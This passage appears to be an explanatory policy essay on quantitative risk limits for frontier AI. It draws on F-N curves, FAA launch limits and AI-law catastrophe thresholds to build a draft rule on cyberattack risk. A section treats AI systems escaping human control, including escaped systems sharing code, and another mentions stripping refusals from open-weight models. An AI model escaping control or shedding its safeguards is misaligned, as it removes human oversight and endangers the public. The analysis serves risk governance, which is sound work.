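Regulators often draw societal risk as an F-N curve. The horizontal axis shows a number of deaths, N, and the vertical axis shows F, the yearly frequency of accidents that kill N or more people. Both scales usually rise by factors of ten. F never rises as N grows, because accidents that kill more people are also counted at every smaller N.

An invented chemical plant could have three kinds of accident:

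- a fire that kills 5 people, once in 1,000 years;
- an explosion that kills 60, once in 10,000 years;
- a toxic cloud that kills 400, once in 50,000 years.

The height of the curve at 50 deaths is the sum of the frequencies of the explosion and the cloud, which is 120 per million years. At 100 deaths only the cloud counts, so the curve drops to 20 per million years.

HSE's limit for accidents that kill 50 or more people is a single point on such a graph. The limit is one in 5,000 a year, or 200 per million, so the plant, at 120, passes. HSE derived it from a group of industrial installations on Canvey Island in the Thames estuary. Parliament discussed the reports on their risks, and ministers judged the risk just tolerable after improvements. HSE warns that the limit applies directly only to major industrial sites and may not suit a burst dam or a crush at a football ground, which is a reason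 not to transfer it to AI.

The Dutch rule for industrial sites was a line across the whole graph:

F ≤ 0.001 / N²

For accidents that kill 10 or more people, N² is 100 and the allowed frequency is one in 100,000 a year. For 100 or more, N² is 10,000 and the allowed frequency is one in 10 million a year, so an accident ten times as large must be 100 times as rare. At 50 deaths, the line allows 0.4 accidents per million years. The invented plant's frequency is 300 times that limit, and the British criterion allows a frequency 500 times as high as the Dutch line does. The Dutch line was typical of its time. The Danish Environmental Protection Agency (2009) found that practice in several European countries had converged on the same starting point and slope.

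Engineers call the Dutch line risk-averse. A risk-neutral line would divide by N instead of N², so an accident ten times as large would have to be only ten times as rare. The argument for squaring, as TU Delft describes it, is that people may mind 1,000 deaths in one explosion more than 1,000 deaths in separate road accidents. A large disaster can also overwhelm hospitals and damage institutions in ways that scattered deaths don't. The objection is that squaring gives each death in a large accident more weight than each death in a small one. At 10 deaths, the Dutch line allows an average of one death per 10,000 years (10 × one in 100,000), and at 100 deaths only one per 100,000 years.

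Squaring also makes the limit extremely small for the largest harms. The Dutch formula would allow an event that kills a million people only once in a million billion years. No estimate could show that an AI model met such a limit.

Neither country has used its criterion as a strict test. According to HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, which covers sites with major accident hazards, HSE's policy was not to enforce reductions in risks that were purely societal. In the Netherlands, the line was a guide value with no hard legal force, according to *Veranderingen externe veiligheidsbeleid omgevingsveiligheid en de omgevingswet* by NIPV, the Dutch public safety institute. Officials had to justify the risk from a plant even if it was below the line. According to NIPV's *Impact van de omgevingswet op externe veiligheid*, the Environment and Planning Act, which took effect in January 2024,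 kept the test for individual risk but replaced the one for group risk with "attention areas" around a site for fire, explosion and toxic clouds.

An F-N curve can still show an increase in risk that a single cut-off misses. In the invented cyber case, the yearly probability of an attack that causes at least $10 billion in damage is 2.00%. Suppose the probability of one that causes at least $100 billion is 0.10%. A new model might not help ordinary criminals but might help the most capable groups do much more damage with attacks they would have carried out anyway. The second probability could then double to 0.20% while the first stayed at 2.00%, and this would not count as an increase under the draft rule.

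A regulator could close this gap by adding a second limit at $100 billion. This limit would be a tenth of the first if the regulator were risk-neutral, or a hundredth if it used the Dutch slope. The regulator would then need a second estimate, for an event even further outside experience. The draft rule will keep a single cut-off for simplicity, but a real rule should probably have at least two.

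### How broad the category is

A limit has to get stricter as the category it covers gets narrower, because each narrow category is only part of the total risk. For example, until 2016 the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) set a separate limit for each of three hazards that rocket launches pose to the public: falling debris, toxic gas, and the blast wave from an explosion. Each limit was 0.00003 expected casualties (people killed or seriously injured) per launch, which is an average of 30 per million launches.

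The FAA's *Changing the Collective Risk Limits for Launches and Reentries* (2016) merged the three separate hazard limits into one limit of 1 × 10⁻⁴, or 100 in a million, close to the old total of 90. A limit of 100 in a million for each hazard would have more than tripled the total permitted risk. Even when the total is the same, a merged limit is looser than separate ones. A rocket with a debris risk of 80 in a million and no other hazards meets the merged limit, though it would have exceeded the old limit for debris.

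The FAA gave the limit to one significant figure, so an estimate of 149 in a million rounds down to 1 × 10⁻⁴ and passes. ACTA, a firm that analyzes launch risk, objected that this let companies exceed Air Force and NASA practice by 50%. The FAA replied that nobody can estimate launch risk precisely enough to tell 100 in a million from 149. For one launch of the Delta II, a rocket that had flown 227 times, accepted methods put the chance of failure anywhere from under 2% to over 4%. The FAA is probably right that the estimates are too imprecise, but that is an equally good reason to round up.

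Companies have an incentive to argue for more categories. Test flights of SpaceX's Starship that nearly reach orbit come under a single limit for the whole trip. The FAA's *Waiver of Launch Collective Risk Limit for a Near-Orbital Trajectory* describes SpaceX's request for two limits of 100 in a million, which would double the permitted total. The FAA has allowed separate limits for launch and reentry on orbital missions since 2016 because it considers them separate events. It refused to split the limit for suborbital flights because a rocket on such a flight must come down once it is launched, so there is no separate decision to reenter.

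Splitting can also leave gaps. A spacecraft that breaks down in orbit and later falls to Earth on its own is outside both limits, because the FAA has authority only over deliberate reentries.

The expected number of casualties is the same for one accident that injures 100 people as for 100 accidents that injure one each. The current regulation, eCFR's *§ 450.101 Safety criteria*, addresses this with additional tests. No member of the public may face more than a one in a million chance of becoming a casualty in a launch. Operators must also guard against rare failures with very severe consequences, such as by fitting a system that can end the flight.

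In the cyber case, a regulator that sets separate limits for attacks on power grids, banks and hospitals would have to divide Y, the limit originally meant for all cyberattacks, among them. If each limit were as large as Y, a developer could add up to three times as much risk. Separate limits can still be reasonable because, as Koessler and colleagues note, the data may be better for some kinds of harm than others, and different government departments hold the relevant information.

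### Period and place

The formula 1 − e^(−fT) from the opening section shows how much the choice of period matters. A yearly probability of 2.00% corresponds to a rate of 0.0202 per year. Over five years the exponent is −0.101, so the probability is 9.6%.

If a model raised the yearly probability from 2.00% to 2.10% (a hypothetical increase), the five-year probability would rise from 9.61% to 10.07%. The model would add 0.10 percentage points over one year and 0.46 over five. A regulator who lengthened the period from one year to five without raising Y would make the rule almost five times as strict, and a developer who compared the one-year increase with a five-year limit would appear to be well within it.

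The formula assumes that the rate is steady, and for some of the worst harms it won't be. For example, a model's release might enable a group to begin three years of work on a biological weapon, with a 0.03% chance of an attack in the fourth year. The added risk would be zero if measured over the first one, two or three years after release, but 0.03 percentage points over five years.

Repeating the one-year estimate every year doesn't reliably solve this. By the time the attack is less than a year away, the group may have all the help it needs, in which case withdrawing the model would change nothing. Counting the acquisition of the weapon instead of the attack doesn't help, since that also happens after three years. The rule needs either a longer window or a different way of assigning harm to years. For example, it could count any harm that results from the model's use during the first year,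 whenever the harm occurs. The EPA's cancer limits handle long delays by covering a whole lifetime.

For cyberattacks, a year is more reasonable, because criminals can use a new tool within days. But an intruder may spend months inside a network before doing damage, so the rule should date an attack from the first break-in. A year is too short for a model whose weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) anyone can download, because the developer cannot recall those copies and most of their use may come after the first year.

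The place specified can change the size of the harm counted as well as the number of events. Suppose a third of the damage from a $12 billion attack falls in the United States. An American regulator that counted only domestic losses would record $4 billion, which is below the cut-off. Koessler and colleagues think the territory for AI may have to be unrestricted, since companies sell their services globally and an attacker can reach almost any connected system. That is sensible for estimating the risk, but a national regulator may find it politically difficult to restrict a domestic company because of damage abroad.

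### Which effects of the model count

The inequality subtracts the baseline, which applies the "but-for" test to probabilities. This can work even when nobody could tell whether a particular attack would have happened without the model. If a model raises the yearly probability of an attack from 2.00% to 2.10%, about one in 21 of the attacks that then occur would not have happened without it.

The test counts too many harms to work as a regulator's rule. A model's release might lead companies to lay off security staff, and the weaker defenses might lead to a large attack two years later. The attack would not have happened without the model, but few people would want a developer to forecast it. Koessler and colleagues suggest that a limit could cover only first-order effects, which come directly from developing, deploying or using the system. Harm to users and harm by malicious users would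 count, but harm to workers who lose their jobs to AI would not. They admit that the boundary is blurry and needs clear rules. For example, harm from a stolen copy of the model is hard to classify, because the thief makes a separate decision but relies on the developer's work.

The test can also count too little harm. If criminals could have carried out the same attack with any of three equally capable models, each developer can truthfully claim that the attack would have happened without its model. The three models together made the attack possible, but under the test none of them counts as a cause. Legislators often use looser language for this reason. California's AI law refers to a model that will "materially contribute" to a harm, which can cover all three. That phrase is useful for assigning blame but hard to express as a difference between two probabilities, so a limit on added risk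 has to address the problem through its choice of baseline.

The specification should also say whether the estimate counts a model's helpful effects, because a model that finds a software flaw for a criminal can also find it for the company that wrote the software. Leaving out defensive uses will overstate the increase in the probability of harm, but if they are included, a developer can easily make a dangerous model look harmless by assuming that defenders will adopt it quickly.

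### How laws and companies define a catastrophe

Several AI laws and policies already define catastrophic harm, but with very different cut-offs. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Google, Meta and OpenAI, notes in *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025) that developers have no standard numerical definition. For comparison, it cites Britain's National Risk Register, which classes an event as catastrophic if it kills more than 1,000 people or costs tens of billions of pounds.

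California's SB 53, a 2025 transparency law for frontier developers, has a much lower cut-off of more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. New York's legislature chose 100 people or $1 billion when it passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, but the governor then negotiated amendments that brought the act closer to California's law. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the company's policy on severe risks, used a far higher cut-off.

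The most recent definition is in a draft federal bill that Anthropic circulated in Congress and Politico published in October 2026. Novara Media's *Rogue AI Must Threaten 50 Lives Before Being Shut Down, Anthropic Suggests* (2026) quotes the bill's thresholds, which match California's. Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, said the company took the language directly from California law but acknowledged that it may be time to re-evaluate the thresholds. Under the bill, the government could seek to block a model for only three kinds of risk: the release of a biological weapon, a cataclysmic cyberattack, and a model escaping its developer's control (Wilkins, *Anthropic Secretly Lobbying Government to Only Shut Down an AI Model*, 2026).

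| Definition | People killed or seriously injured | Damage | Permitted probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | More than 50 | More than $1 billion, to property | None given; the risk must be "foreseeable and material" |
| RAISE Act, as passed in June 2025 | 100 or more | At least $1 billion | None given; the risk must not be "unreasonable" |
| OpenAI's framework, April 2025 | Thousands | Hundreds of billions of dollars | None given; safeguards must sufficiently minimize the risk |
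| Anthropic's draft bill, October 2026 | More than 50 | More than $1 billion, to property | None given; "foreseeable and material", and "imminent" before the government can block a model |
| HSE's criterion for industrial sites | 50 or more (deaths only) | Not covered | One in 5,000 a year |

None of the four AI documents states a permitted probability, so in the terms of an F-N curve, they give N but not F. HSE's criterion uses almost the same number of people as California's law, but it also includes a frequency, so an engineer can check whether a plant meets it. Nobody can do the same with "foreseeable and material". A one in ten chance of killing 51 people surely qualifies and a one in a billion chance surely doesn't, but a developer whose estimate is one in 5,000 cannot tell whether it does.

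Much of the press coverage of the draft bill focused on the 50 lives. The condition that a threat be "imminent" probably matters more, since it could rule out action against a model that was likely to kill thousands of people, but not soon. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz called the conditions for intervention an "absurdly high bar", and it is hard to tell how strict they are without a probability.

The documents also imply different exchange rates between people and money. Dividing the damage threshold by the number of people gives about $20 million per person in California, $10 million in New York's original version, and very roughly $100 million in OpenAI's definition. The drafters may not have intended this comparison, but a company that followed OpenAI's definition would treat a purely financial disaster as less serious, relative to harm to people, than California does.

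### The harm in the draft rule

A $10 billion cyberattack is ten times California's cut-off and well short of OpenAI's. It might not meet California's definition at all, though, because an attack that stops payments or shuts ports can cost the economy billions while damaging very little property. The draft rule therefore needs its own definition of damage. With the harm, period and place filled in, it becomes:

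> Releasing the model must not raise the probability of a major cyberattack more than [ ] percentage points above [ ]. A major cyberattack is one that begins within 12 months of release and causes at least $10 billion in damage worldwide. [ ] will estimate the increase, and the release may go ahead if [ ].

Four definitions go with it:

- **Damage** is the cost of repairs and ransoms, plus the income that victims, their customers and their suppliers lose within a year of the first break-in, in 2026 dollars. Falls in share prices don't count, because they mostly reflect the same losses.
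- **One attack** includes every break-in by the same group that relies on the same malicious program or software flaw.
- **The start of an attack** is the first break-in, even if the damage comes later.
- **The model's effects** are those of people who use it to attack or defend computer systems, including people with stolen or modified copies, and of anything the model does without instructions. Effects that come about through the job market or through other AI companies' decisions don't count.

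The hypothetical 2.00% is the yearly probability that an attack meeting these definitions would occur without the model under review. If a regulator lowered the cut-off to $1 billion or counted only American losses, it would need a new baseline before anyone could measure an increase.

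## Choosing the baseline and measuring the increase

Suppose a developer plans to release a model that would raise the yearly probability of a major cyberattack, as the draft rule defines it, from 2.00% to 2.08%. (All the attack probabilities here are invented.) Whether that increase is large depends on how the regulator measures it and on what the 2.00% includes.

### Absolute increase, relative increase and extra risk

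The same change produces three very different numbers:

- The absolute increase is 2.08% − 2.00% = 0.08 percentage points.
- The ratio is 2.08 / 2.00 = 1.04, so the relative increase is 4%.
- The "extra risk" is 0.08 / 98.00 = 0.082%.

Extra risk, a measure from toxicology, is the absolute increase divided by the probability that the harm would not have happened anyway, which is 98% in this case. Suppose 40% of untreated rats develop tumors, and 46% of rats that receive a chemical do. The absolute increase is 6 percentage points, but the chemical could only make a difference to the 60% of rats that would not have developed tumors anyway, so the extra risk is 6/60, or 10%.

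Extra risk and the absolute increase are nearly equal when a harm is rare, but they diverge when it is common. When attacks double from five a year to ten, as in the opening section's example, the absolute increase is only 0.67 points. The extra risk is 99.3%, because almost every year that would have passed without an attack now has one. A regulator limiting the probability of frequent attacks could therefore use extra risk. At a baseline of 2.00%, the gap between an absolute increase of 0.080 and an extra risk of 0.082 is much smaller than the error in any estimate, so the draft rule can keep the absolute increase, which is simpler.

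A relative increase is the measure most likely to mislead. Koessler and colleagues recommend absolute increases instead, because a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks. Sharks kill about six people a year worldwide, so 5% more would be about one extra death every three years. The heart disease that leads to heart attacks kills about nine million people a year, so 5% more would be about 450,000 extra deaths a year.

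One AI model might double the probability of a rare kind of attack from 0.001% to 0.002%, while another raises the probability of a common kind from 20% to 20.8%. The second model adds 800 times as many percentage points, even though "twice as likely" sounds much worse than "4% more likely". If the two attacks are equally severe, the second model is more worrying.

An advantage of relative measures is that they can be used without knowing the baseline probability. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025), a brief from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a nonprofit in London, points out that relative comparisons can be meaningful even when the absolute probabilities are uncertain. For example, an experiment might show that a model makes criminals 4% more likely to succeed. If the baseline is between 1% and 5%, the absolute increase is between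 0.04 and 0.20 percentage points. Without a more precise baseline, a developer could show that the model met a relative limit of 5%, but not an absolute limit of 0.10 points.

Although convenient, a relative limit permits larger absolute increases as the baseline risk grows. A 4% rise is 0.08 percentage points when the baseline is 2% and 0.40 percentage points when it is 10%. A regulator would normally want to become stricter in a more dangerous world, or at least no more lenient. Koessler and colleagues are right about the limit, but developers will often have to estimate a ratio and then multiply it by someone else's estimate of the baseline.

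### What the baseline could include

So far the 2.00% has been the probability "without the model under review". That could still describe several different worlds. Suppose the probability with the new model on the market is 2.08%, whichever comparison the developer chooses:

| What the baseline includes | Probability at the baseline | Increase |
|---|---|---|
| No modern AI | 1.50% | 0.58 points |
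| AI models available at the end of 2023 | 1.60% | 0.48 points |
| Competitors' current models, including open-weight ones | 1.95% | 0.13 points |
| Competitors' current models and the company's own previous model | 2.00% | 0.08 points |
| All of those, and a similar model that a rival will release next month | 2.07% | 0.01 points |

The model is the same in every row, but the reported increase falls from 0.58 points to 0.01. If the limit were 0.10 points, the model would fail against three of these baselines and pass against two.

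Alaga and Chen (2025), in *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting*, divide baselines into pre-AI baselines, which exclude modern AI systems (for instance, by allowing only 2023 technology), and post-AI baselines, which include the most dangerous models already available. They reviewed developers' safety policies and found that companies did not consistently specify which kind they used. They recommend that companies do so, because a shift towards post-AI baselines can make each model look safe while the combined risk becomes unacceptable.

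Williams and colleagues also mention a "human" baseline, which compares a model with people who attempt the same task. This measures ability rather than risk. A model that is worse than an expert at writing malicious software may still be dangerous if criminals can't hire the expert.

The increase over a pre-AI baseline can be measured in two ways. The 0.48-point increase in the table compares the probability of harm in 2023 with the probability today once the new model is added, so most of it comes from other models released in the meantime. It would be harsh to attribute all of it to one developer. The alternative is to estimate what the new model would add if it were the only one released since 2023. That might raise the probability from 1.60% to 2.05%, an increase of 0.45 points, which is still far above 0.08 but measures what this model lets criminals do.

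Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) uses this kind of comparison in a capability threshold for models that could replace the rare experts a team would otherwise need to develop new biological or chemical weapons. A footnote illustrates "otherwise" with a world that has only the best AI models of 2023. The threshold therefore doesn't become harder to reach each time a competitor releases a more capable model.

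The Frontier Model Forum sees two difficulties with fixed baselines. The first is that threats change for reasons unrelated to AI. A regulator can deal with this by keeping only the list of AI models fixed and updating everything else, such as the number of criminal groups and the quality of companies' defenses. The second, which is much harder to resolve, is that a fixed baseline could handicap a careful developer if rivals go ahead with weaker safeguards.

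A company's own previous model is a convenient comparison, because the company can run the same tests on both. Williams and colleagues cite a 2024 evaluation by Britain's AI Safety Institute, which compared an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet with the earlier one. Such a comparison helps show what has changed, but the previous model is a poor baseline for a limit, because the more dangerous it was, the easier it is for the next one to pass. In the table, counting the company's previous model in the baseline reduces the increase from 0.13 points to 0.08. Koessler and colleagues note that it is often unclear whether a baseline includes the developer's own systems or only those of its competitors.

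### Open-weight models

The case for including a model in the baseline is strongest when its weights are open, because nobody can recall it once people have downloaded copies. Its capabilities are then permanently available to anyone with enough computing power to run it, whereas a company can withdraw a model it hosts on its own servers or add safeguards later.

*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) comes from Concordia AI, a social enterprise that works on AI safety, and the Chinese developer Z.AI. It recommends comparing a new open-weight model with existing tools and with closed models, which people can use but whose weights aren't published, when deciding whether to release it. If the new model only offers what people can already get cheaply and easily, it adds little risk. The framework notes that most evaluations still don't make this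 comparison systematically.

The difficult part is deciding what help a criminal can already get. A closed model may be as capable as the new open-weight one but refuse to help with an attack, and its developer can ban suspicious users. Anyone with some skill can remove the refusals from an open-weight model. Two models with the same test scores may therefore add very different amounts of risk. Tse and colleagues account for this when assessing the new model, by asking developers to test the most dangerous version that a well-resourced group could make by modifying the weights. A fair baseline would also account for it, by counting only the help that criminals can get from closed models despite refusals and bans.

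### Companies that compare themselves with competitors

By October 2025, thirteen organizations had published frameworks for managing severe AI risks. Williams and colleagues found that at least six of them (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon) explicitly or implicitly compared their own models with competitors' models. In some cases, a company could use the comparison to justify weaker safeguards.

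OpenAI's clause, from April 2025, is the most detailed. If another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own requirements. OpenAI says it would first have to confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and judge that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also have to keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's. Fortune (2025) reported that critics objected to the clause when it appeared. In May 2026, OpenAI said the framework containing the clause was still "the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks.

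Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) has a looser version. When Google decides whether the remaining risk of misuse is acceptable, it considers what other public models can do and how well their developers protect them. If similar models have few safeguards, it regards the risk added by its own release as "likely low". Google may also accept weaker security than it normally recommends if that security at least matches what others apply to similar models. Unlike OpenAI, Google does not require its own safeguards to be stronger than the competitor's.

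Three other companies built the comparison into their definitions in February 2025. Microsoft considered how much a model adds to the tools and information already available, including open-weight models. Amazon looked for "material uplift" beyond existing tools and published research. Meta went furthest, applying its "critical" threshold only if a catastrophe would not occur without "this particular model". A second model with the same abilities would therefore apparently never reach the threshold.

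Anthropic has changed its wording the most. Under its May 2025 policy, the company might lower its required safeguards if another developer passed a dangerous threshold without equivalent ones, because its own addition to the risk would be small. The policy in force since July 2026 no longer contains that clause. Anthropic now separates the measures it plans to take regardless of what other developers do from those it recommends to the whole industry, and it does not promise to follow the recommendations on its own. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the February 2026 rewrite that introduced this division dropped the company's commitment to pause but did not lower any existing safeguards.

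The new policy also has a procedure for arguments about marginal risk. If Anthropic concludes that the total risk from the industry's AI systems is high, and justifies going ahead partly because its own share of that risk is small, it must publish an analysis of how its models and safeguards compare with competitors'. It must also explain the benefits of continuing and what it has done to encourage regulation. If the argument plays a major role in the decision, the board and the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust must both agree, in addition to the chief executive.

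This is more transparent than the old clause, and the policy also commits Anthropic to acknowledging when a model poses a significant risk in absolute terms. But neither the policy nor OpenAI's clause gives a number for the maximum tolerable increase. "Small" and "not meaningful" leave the limit undefined, as the draft rule would without a value for Y.

The law doesn't settle the matter either. Williams and colleagues read the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI as allowing companies to compare themselves with open-weight models when deciding how well to protect their own models from theft. Whether companies may do the same for other safeguards is less clear.

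### Why a company would want this comparison

Suppose two models are equally capable of helping criminals plan attacks, but only one refuses to. Criminals will use the other, so the careful developer's safeguards inconvenience legitimate users, cost money, and prevent few attacks or none. The developer might do more good by spending the money on something else.

Anthropic argues that if a careful developer paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research at the frontier. Anthropic says this situation has not yet arisen but looks likely enough to prepare for.

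The argument about safeguards is sound if its factual assumptions are true. Williams and colleagues set out three steps that a company would need to get right before relying on it:

1. Establish that the other model really has the dangerous capability.
2. Establish that the other model really lacks equivalent safeguards.
3. Establish that lowering its own safeguards would not meaningfully increase the total risk.

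Companies find even their own models' capabilities hard to judge. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 with stricter protections, it had not yet determined whether the model had definitely passed the threshold that required them. A company judging a competitor's model may have only public documents, which can be incomplete or exaggerated, and test results that aren't comparable with its own.

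Safeguards are even harder to assess from outside. A competitor may keep some of them secret so that attackers can't study them, and different techniques can work equally well, so a company may underrate safeguards that it can't see or doesn't use itself. A company under commercial pressure is also likely to overrate its own safeguards and underrate everyone else's. Either mistake would lead it to weaken its safeguards when it shouldn't.

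The last step depends on how criminals behave. Williams and colleagues argue that the total risk of misuse stays the same only if criminals know about the unprotected model, can easily switch to it, and gain nothing from using both models together. They consider the first two conditions questionable and the third unlikely.

The running example shows how much the conditions matter. Suppose an unprotected model would raise the yearly probability of a major attack from 2.00% to 2.08% if every criminal group used it. A rival has released such a model, but only groups responsible for three quarters of the added risk know about it and can run it, so the probability is 2.06%. If the careful developer drops its safeguards, its better-known model reaches the remaining groups and raises the probability to 2.08%, an increase of 0.02 percentage points, even though an equally capable unprotected model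 was already available. The increase would be larger if some groups could combine the two models to do things that neither model can do alone.

The argument is weaker still for accidents. When a chatbot gives dangerous medical advice, the number of people harmed depends on how many people use the chatbot. A second company that lowers its standards exposes its own users, and the fact that another company's users were already exposed does not protect them.

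### Risk creep

Risk creep is a large total increase in risk that builds up from small increases, each accepted separately. It happens when each release becomes part of the baseline for the next.

Suppose seven models come out one after another, and each adds 0.08 points to the probability left by the one before:

2.00% → 2.08% → 2.16% → 2.24% → 2.32% → 2.40% → 2.48% → 2.56%

If the limit were 0.10 points per release, all seven would pass. Together they add 0.56 points, more than five times the limit, and raise the frequency of a major attack from about one year in 50 to about one in 39. A single release that added 0.56 points would fail, so a developer could get a dangerous model approved by releasing it in seven smaller steps.

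A limit on the relative increase would make the problem slightly worse, because each increase would be a percentage of a higher probability than the last. If each release multiplied the probability by 1.04, a probability of 2.00% would rise to 2.00% × 1.04⁷, or 2.63%, after seven releases.

With a dozen developers each releasing several models a year, seven releases could take only a few months. The Frontier Model Forum warned about the problem in June 2025, and Williams and colleagues call it the "boiling frog" dynamic. They distinguish it from a sudden race to the bottom, in which one company drops its safeguards and others quickly follow. OpenAI's condition that its safeguards must stay stronger than the competitor's gives only limited protection against a race, since it allows OpenAI to approach the level of the least careful developer.

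Open-weight releases make creep harder to reverse. Tse and colleagues sensibly recommend that developers periodically check whether the cumulative trend warrants a stricter threshold. But if a developer finds after its seventh release that the total is too high, people will already have downloaded all seven models.

The total won't always rise this steadily. Better defenses, perhaps built with the help of the same models, might lower the probability by 0.30 points over the same period, leaving a net rise of 0.26 points. A moving baseline would hide both the improvement and the deterioration because it discards the starting point. Tracking whether the world is getting more dangerous requires repeatedly comparing the current risk with the risk on a fixed date.

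Regulatory Guide 1.174 allows the baseline to change but caps a nuclear plant's total risk. Nobody has set a shared cap on the total risk from all AI developers.

### When either of two models would be enough

Suppose instead that two companies release equally capable models, and that criminals need only one of them. The yearly probability of a major attack is 2.00% without either model and 2.08% with one or both, because the second model adds nothing new.

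Under the "but-for" test, each company has added zero to the probability of harm, even though together they have added 0.08 points. Measuring the increase from each release in order avoids the absurd total of zero, but it attributes the whole increase to the company that released first and none to a rival that released the same thing a week later.

The problem gets worse if companies may include competitors' future models in the baseline. Before either of two companies has released its model, each could argue that the other will soon release an equivalent one, so its own release will make no difference. Both then release their models, which makes both predictions true. If both had waited, the probability would have stayed at 2.00%. Koessler and colleagues warn that each company may behave recklessly partly because it expects the others to.

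Courts have dealt with a similar problem. Williams and colleagues describe a worker who spends time at five asbestos mines, where exposure at any two would be enough to cause cancer. Each owner can argue that the worker would have become ill anyway, but some legal systems hold every owner liable. A company that removed safeguards because a competitor had none might also be held liable. Because it had once installed them, it would struggle to claim that it could not have foreseen the risk.

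A regulator can get the same result with a limit on added risk by measuring each model against a fixed baseline, as if it were the only new model in the world. The measured increase is then 0.08 points for each company's model, regardless of who released first or what either company expected the other to do. These figures add up to 0.16 points, twice the real increase, so the regulator should not use their sum as the total. The double counting doesn't matter when judging whether an individual model is too dangerous.

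This method also catches much of the creep. If each of the seven models can do everything its predecessors could and a little more, the seventh, measured alone against the original 2.00%, adds 0.56 percentage points and fails. The method would not catch seven separate models that each add 0.08 points from a different source of risk, so the regulator also needs some limit on their combined increase.

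### Loss of control

A relative limit is useless when the harm is an AI system escaping human control, because the baseline is about zero and any multiple of zero is still zero. An absolute limit works for the first such system, but a second developer might claim that the danger already exists and that its own model adds little.

The arithmetic doesn't support that claim. Williams and colleagues give the example of a model with a 1% chance of causing a loss-of-control event. If a second model has the same chance and the two risks are independent, the probability of at least one event is

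1 − (0.99 × 0.99) = 1.99%.

The second developer has added 0.99 percentage points of risk, nearly as much as the first. The second increase is substantially smaller than the first only when the original risk is already very high. If each model had a 50% chance of causing a catastrophe, the second would add 25 percentage points rather than 50, but that difference would not justify releasing it.

The risks may not be independent. The two developers use similar technology, so one hidden flaw could make both models fail, in which case the second would add less than 0.99 points. But several escaped systems might exchange code or make each other's behavior worse, as Williams and colleagues point out, and the second model would then add more. Nobody has the evidence to say which effect is larger. A developer shouldn't be able to claim a smaller increase in risk because of correlation without showing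 that the correlation exists.

Google seems to treat these risks differently from misuse. Its framework lists factors for deciding whether a model that could automate AI research is safe to deploy, including the model's own tendencies and the effectiveness of the safeguards. This list omits the comparison with other companies' models that appears in the equivalent list for misuse. The framework still allows Google to compare its security against theft with what others apply.

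### Does marginal risk excuse dangerous work?

Some people object to using marginal risk at all. In most dangerous industries, a company can't defend its conduct by pointing out that others are just as careless. Williams and colleagues remark that it is hard to imagine an airline persuading a regulator to let it relax its safety measures because a competitor had killed more passengers. On this view, marginal risk is the same excuse in technical language, and it discourages cooperation because each company takes the others' recklessness as given instead of trying to change it.

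A correct calculation of marginal risk would count against the airline, because its passengers are not on the competitor's planes and every accident it causes is an additional one. The same is true of a laboratory that handles a dangerous virus carelessly when another laboratory already does. If each has a 1% chance a year of starting an epidemic, the second adds almost a full percentage point to the annual probability of one. The excuse works only for harms that one company's product would be enough to cause, and measuring each model alone against a fixed baseline removes it in those cases.

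Defenders of AI companies also reply that the objection misses why people work there. Many employees believe their company's participation makes a good outcome more likely, for example by producing safety research that others wouldn't do. They may be right, but their belief is about benefits, and a small marginal risk is not evidence for it. Anthropic's policy keeps marginal risk and benefits somewhat distinct by requiring a separate analysis of benefits whenever the company relies on marginal risk.

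A more practical reason to keep the concept is that regulators have limited time and want to know which restrictions would prevent harm. Forcing a company to maintain an expensive safeguard that criminals can easily avoid may achieve less than spending the same effort on hospitals' computer security, but a regulator can't tell without some estimate of the difference each measure makes.

The argument for including competitors' models in the baseline is also much weaker when a regulator makes it than when a company does. A company can't control its rivals, but a regulator with authority over all of them can impose the same safeguards on everyone, so it has no reason to treat their carelessness as given. It does have to accept open-weight models that are already in circulation and models from countries outside its reach. Those are the only competitors' models it has good reason to include in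 a legal baseline.

### The baseline in the draft rule

These considerations favor an absolute limit, a fixed date, and an assessment of each model on its own. The draft rule becomes:

> Releasing the model must not raise the probability of a major cyberattack by more than [ ] percentage points above what it would be if the only AI models available were those that were publicly available on December 31, 2026. A major cyberattack is one that begins within 12 months of release and causes at least $10 billion in damage worldwide. [ ] will estimate the increase, and the release may go ahead if [ ].

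Under the new wording, the estimate adds the model under review to the models of December 2026 and ignores all others released since, including the developer's own. For everything other than AI models, such as the number of criminal groups and the state of companies' defenses, it uses conditions at the time the developer applies. The invented 2.00% is now the probability of harm with the December 2026 models, and the model under review would raise it by 0.08 percentage points.

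This baseline will become harder to use as it ages. By 2030, newer models will have been around for years, and estimates of what would happen without them will be partly guesswork. The rule could also block a model that adds almost nothing to the real danger because a foreign open-weight model can already do the same. The regulator will therefore have to move the baseline date from time to time. It should make that decision itself, not leave it to an applicant, and publish how much added risk the new baseline includes. For example, moving the date from before the seven hypothetical releases to after them would count their 0.56 points of added risk as part of the background.

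## Choosing the largest acceptable increase

The draft rule now specifies the harm and the baseline, but it still lacks Y, the largest increase it permits. According to Koessler and colleagues, regulators in other industries have mostly set such numbers by inferring them from risks that people already run, copying them from one another, or comparing costs with benefits. A government could also ask the public. For the invented cyberattack rule, these methods give very different values for Y.

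### Risks people already run

The engineer Chauncey Starr argued in *Social Benefit versus Technological Risk* (1969) that society had reached acceptable balances of benefit and risk by trial, error and correction. If so, a regulator can find those balances in accident statistics without asking people what risks they accept. Economists call this approach revealed preference. Quest Consultants' *Risk Acceptance Criteria or "How Safe is Safe Enough?"* explains that Starr compared each activity's deaths per hour of exposure with its average yearly benefit per person.

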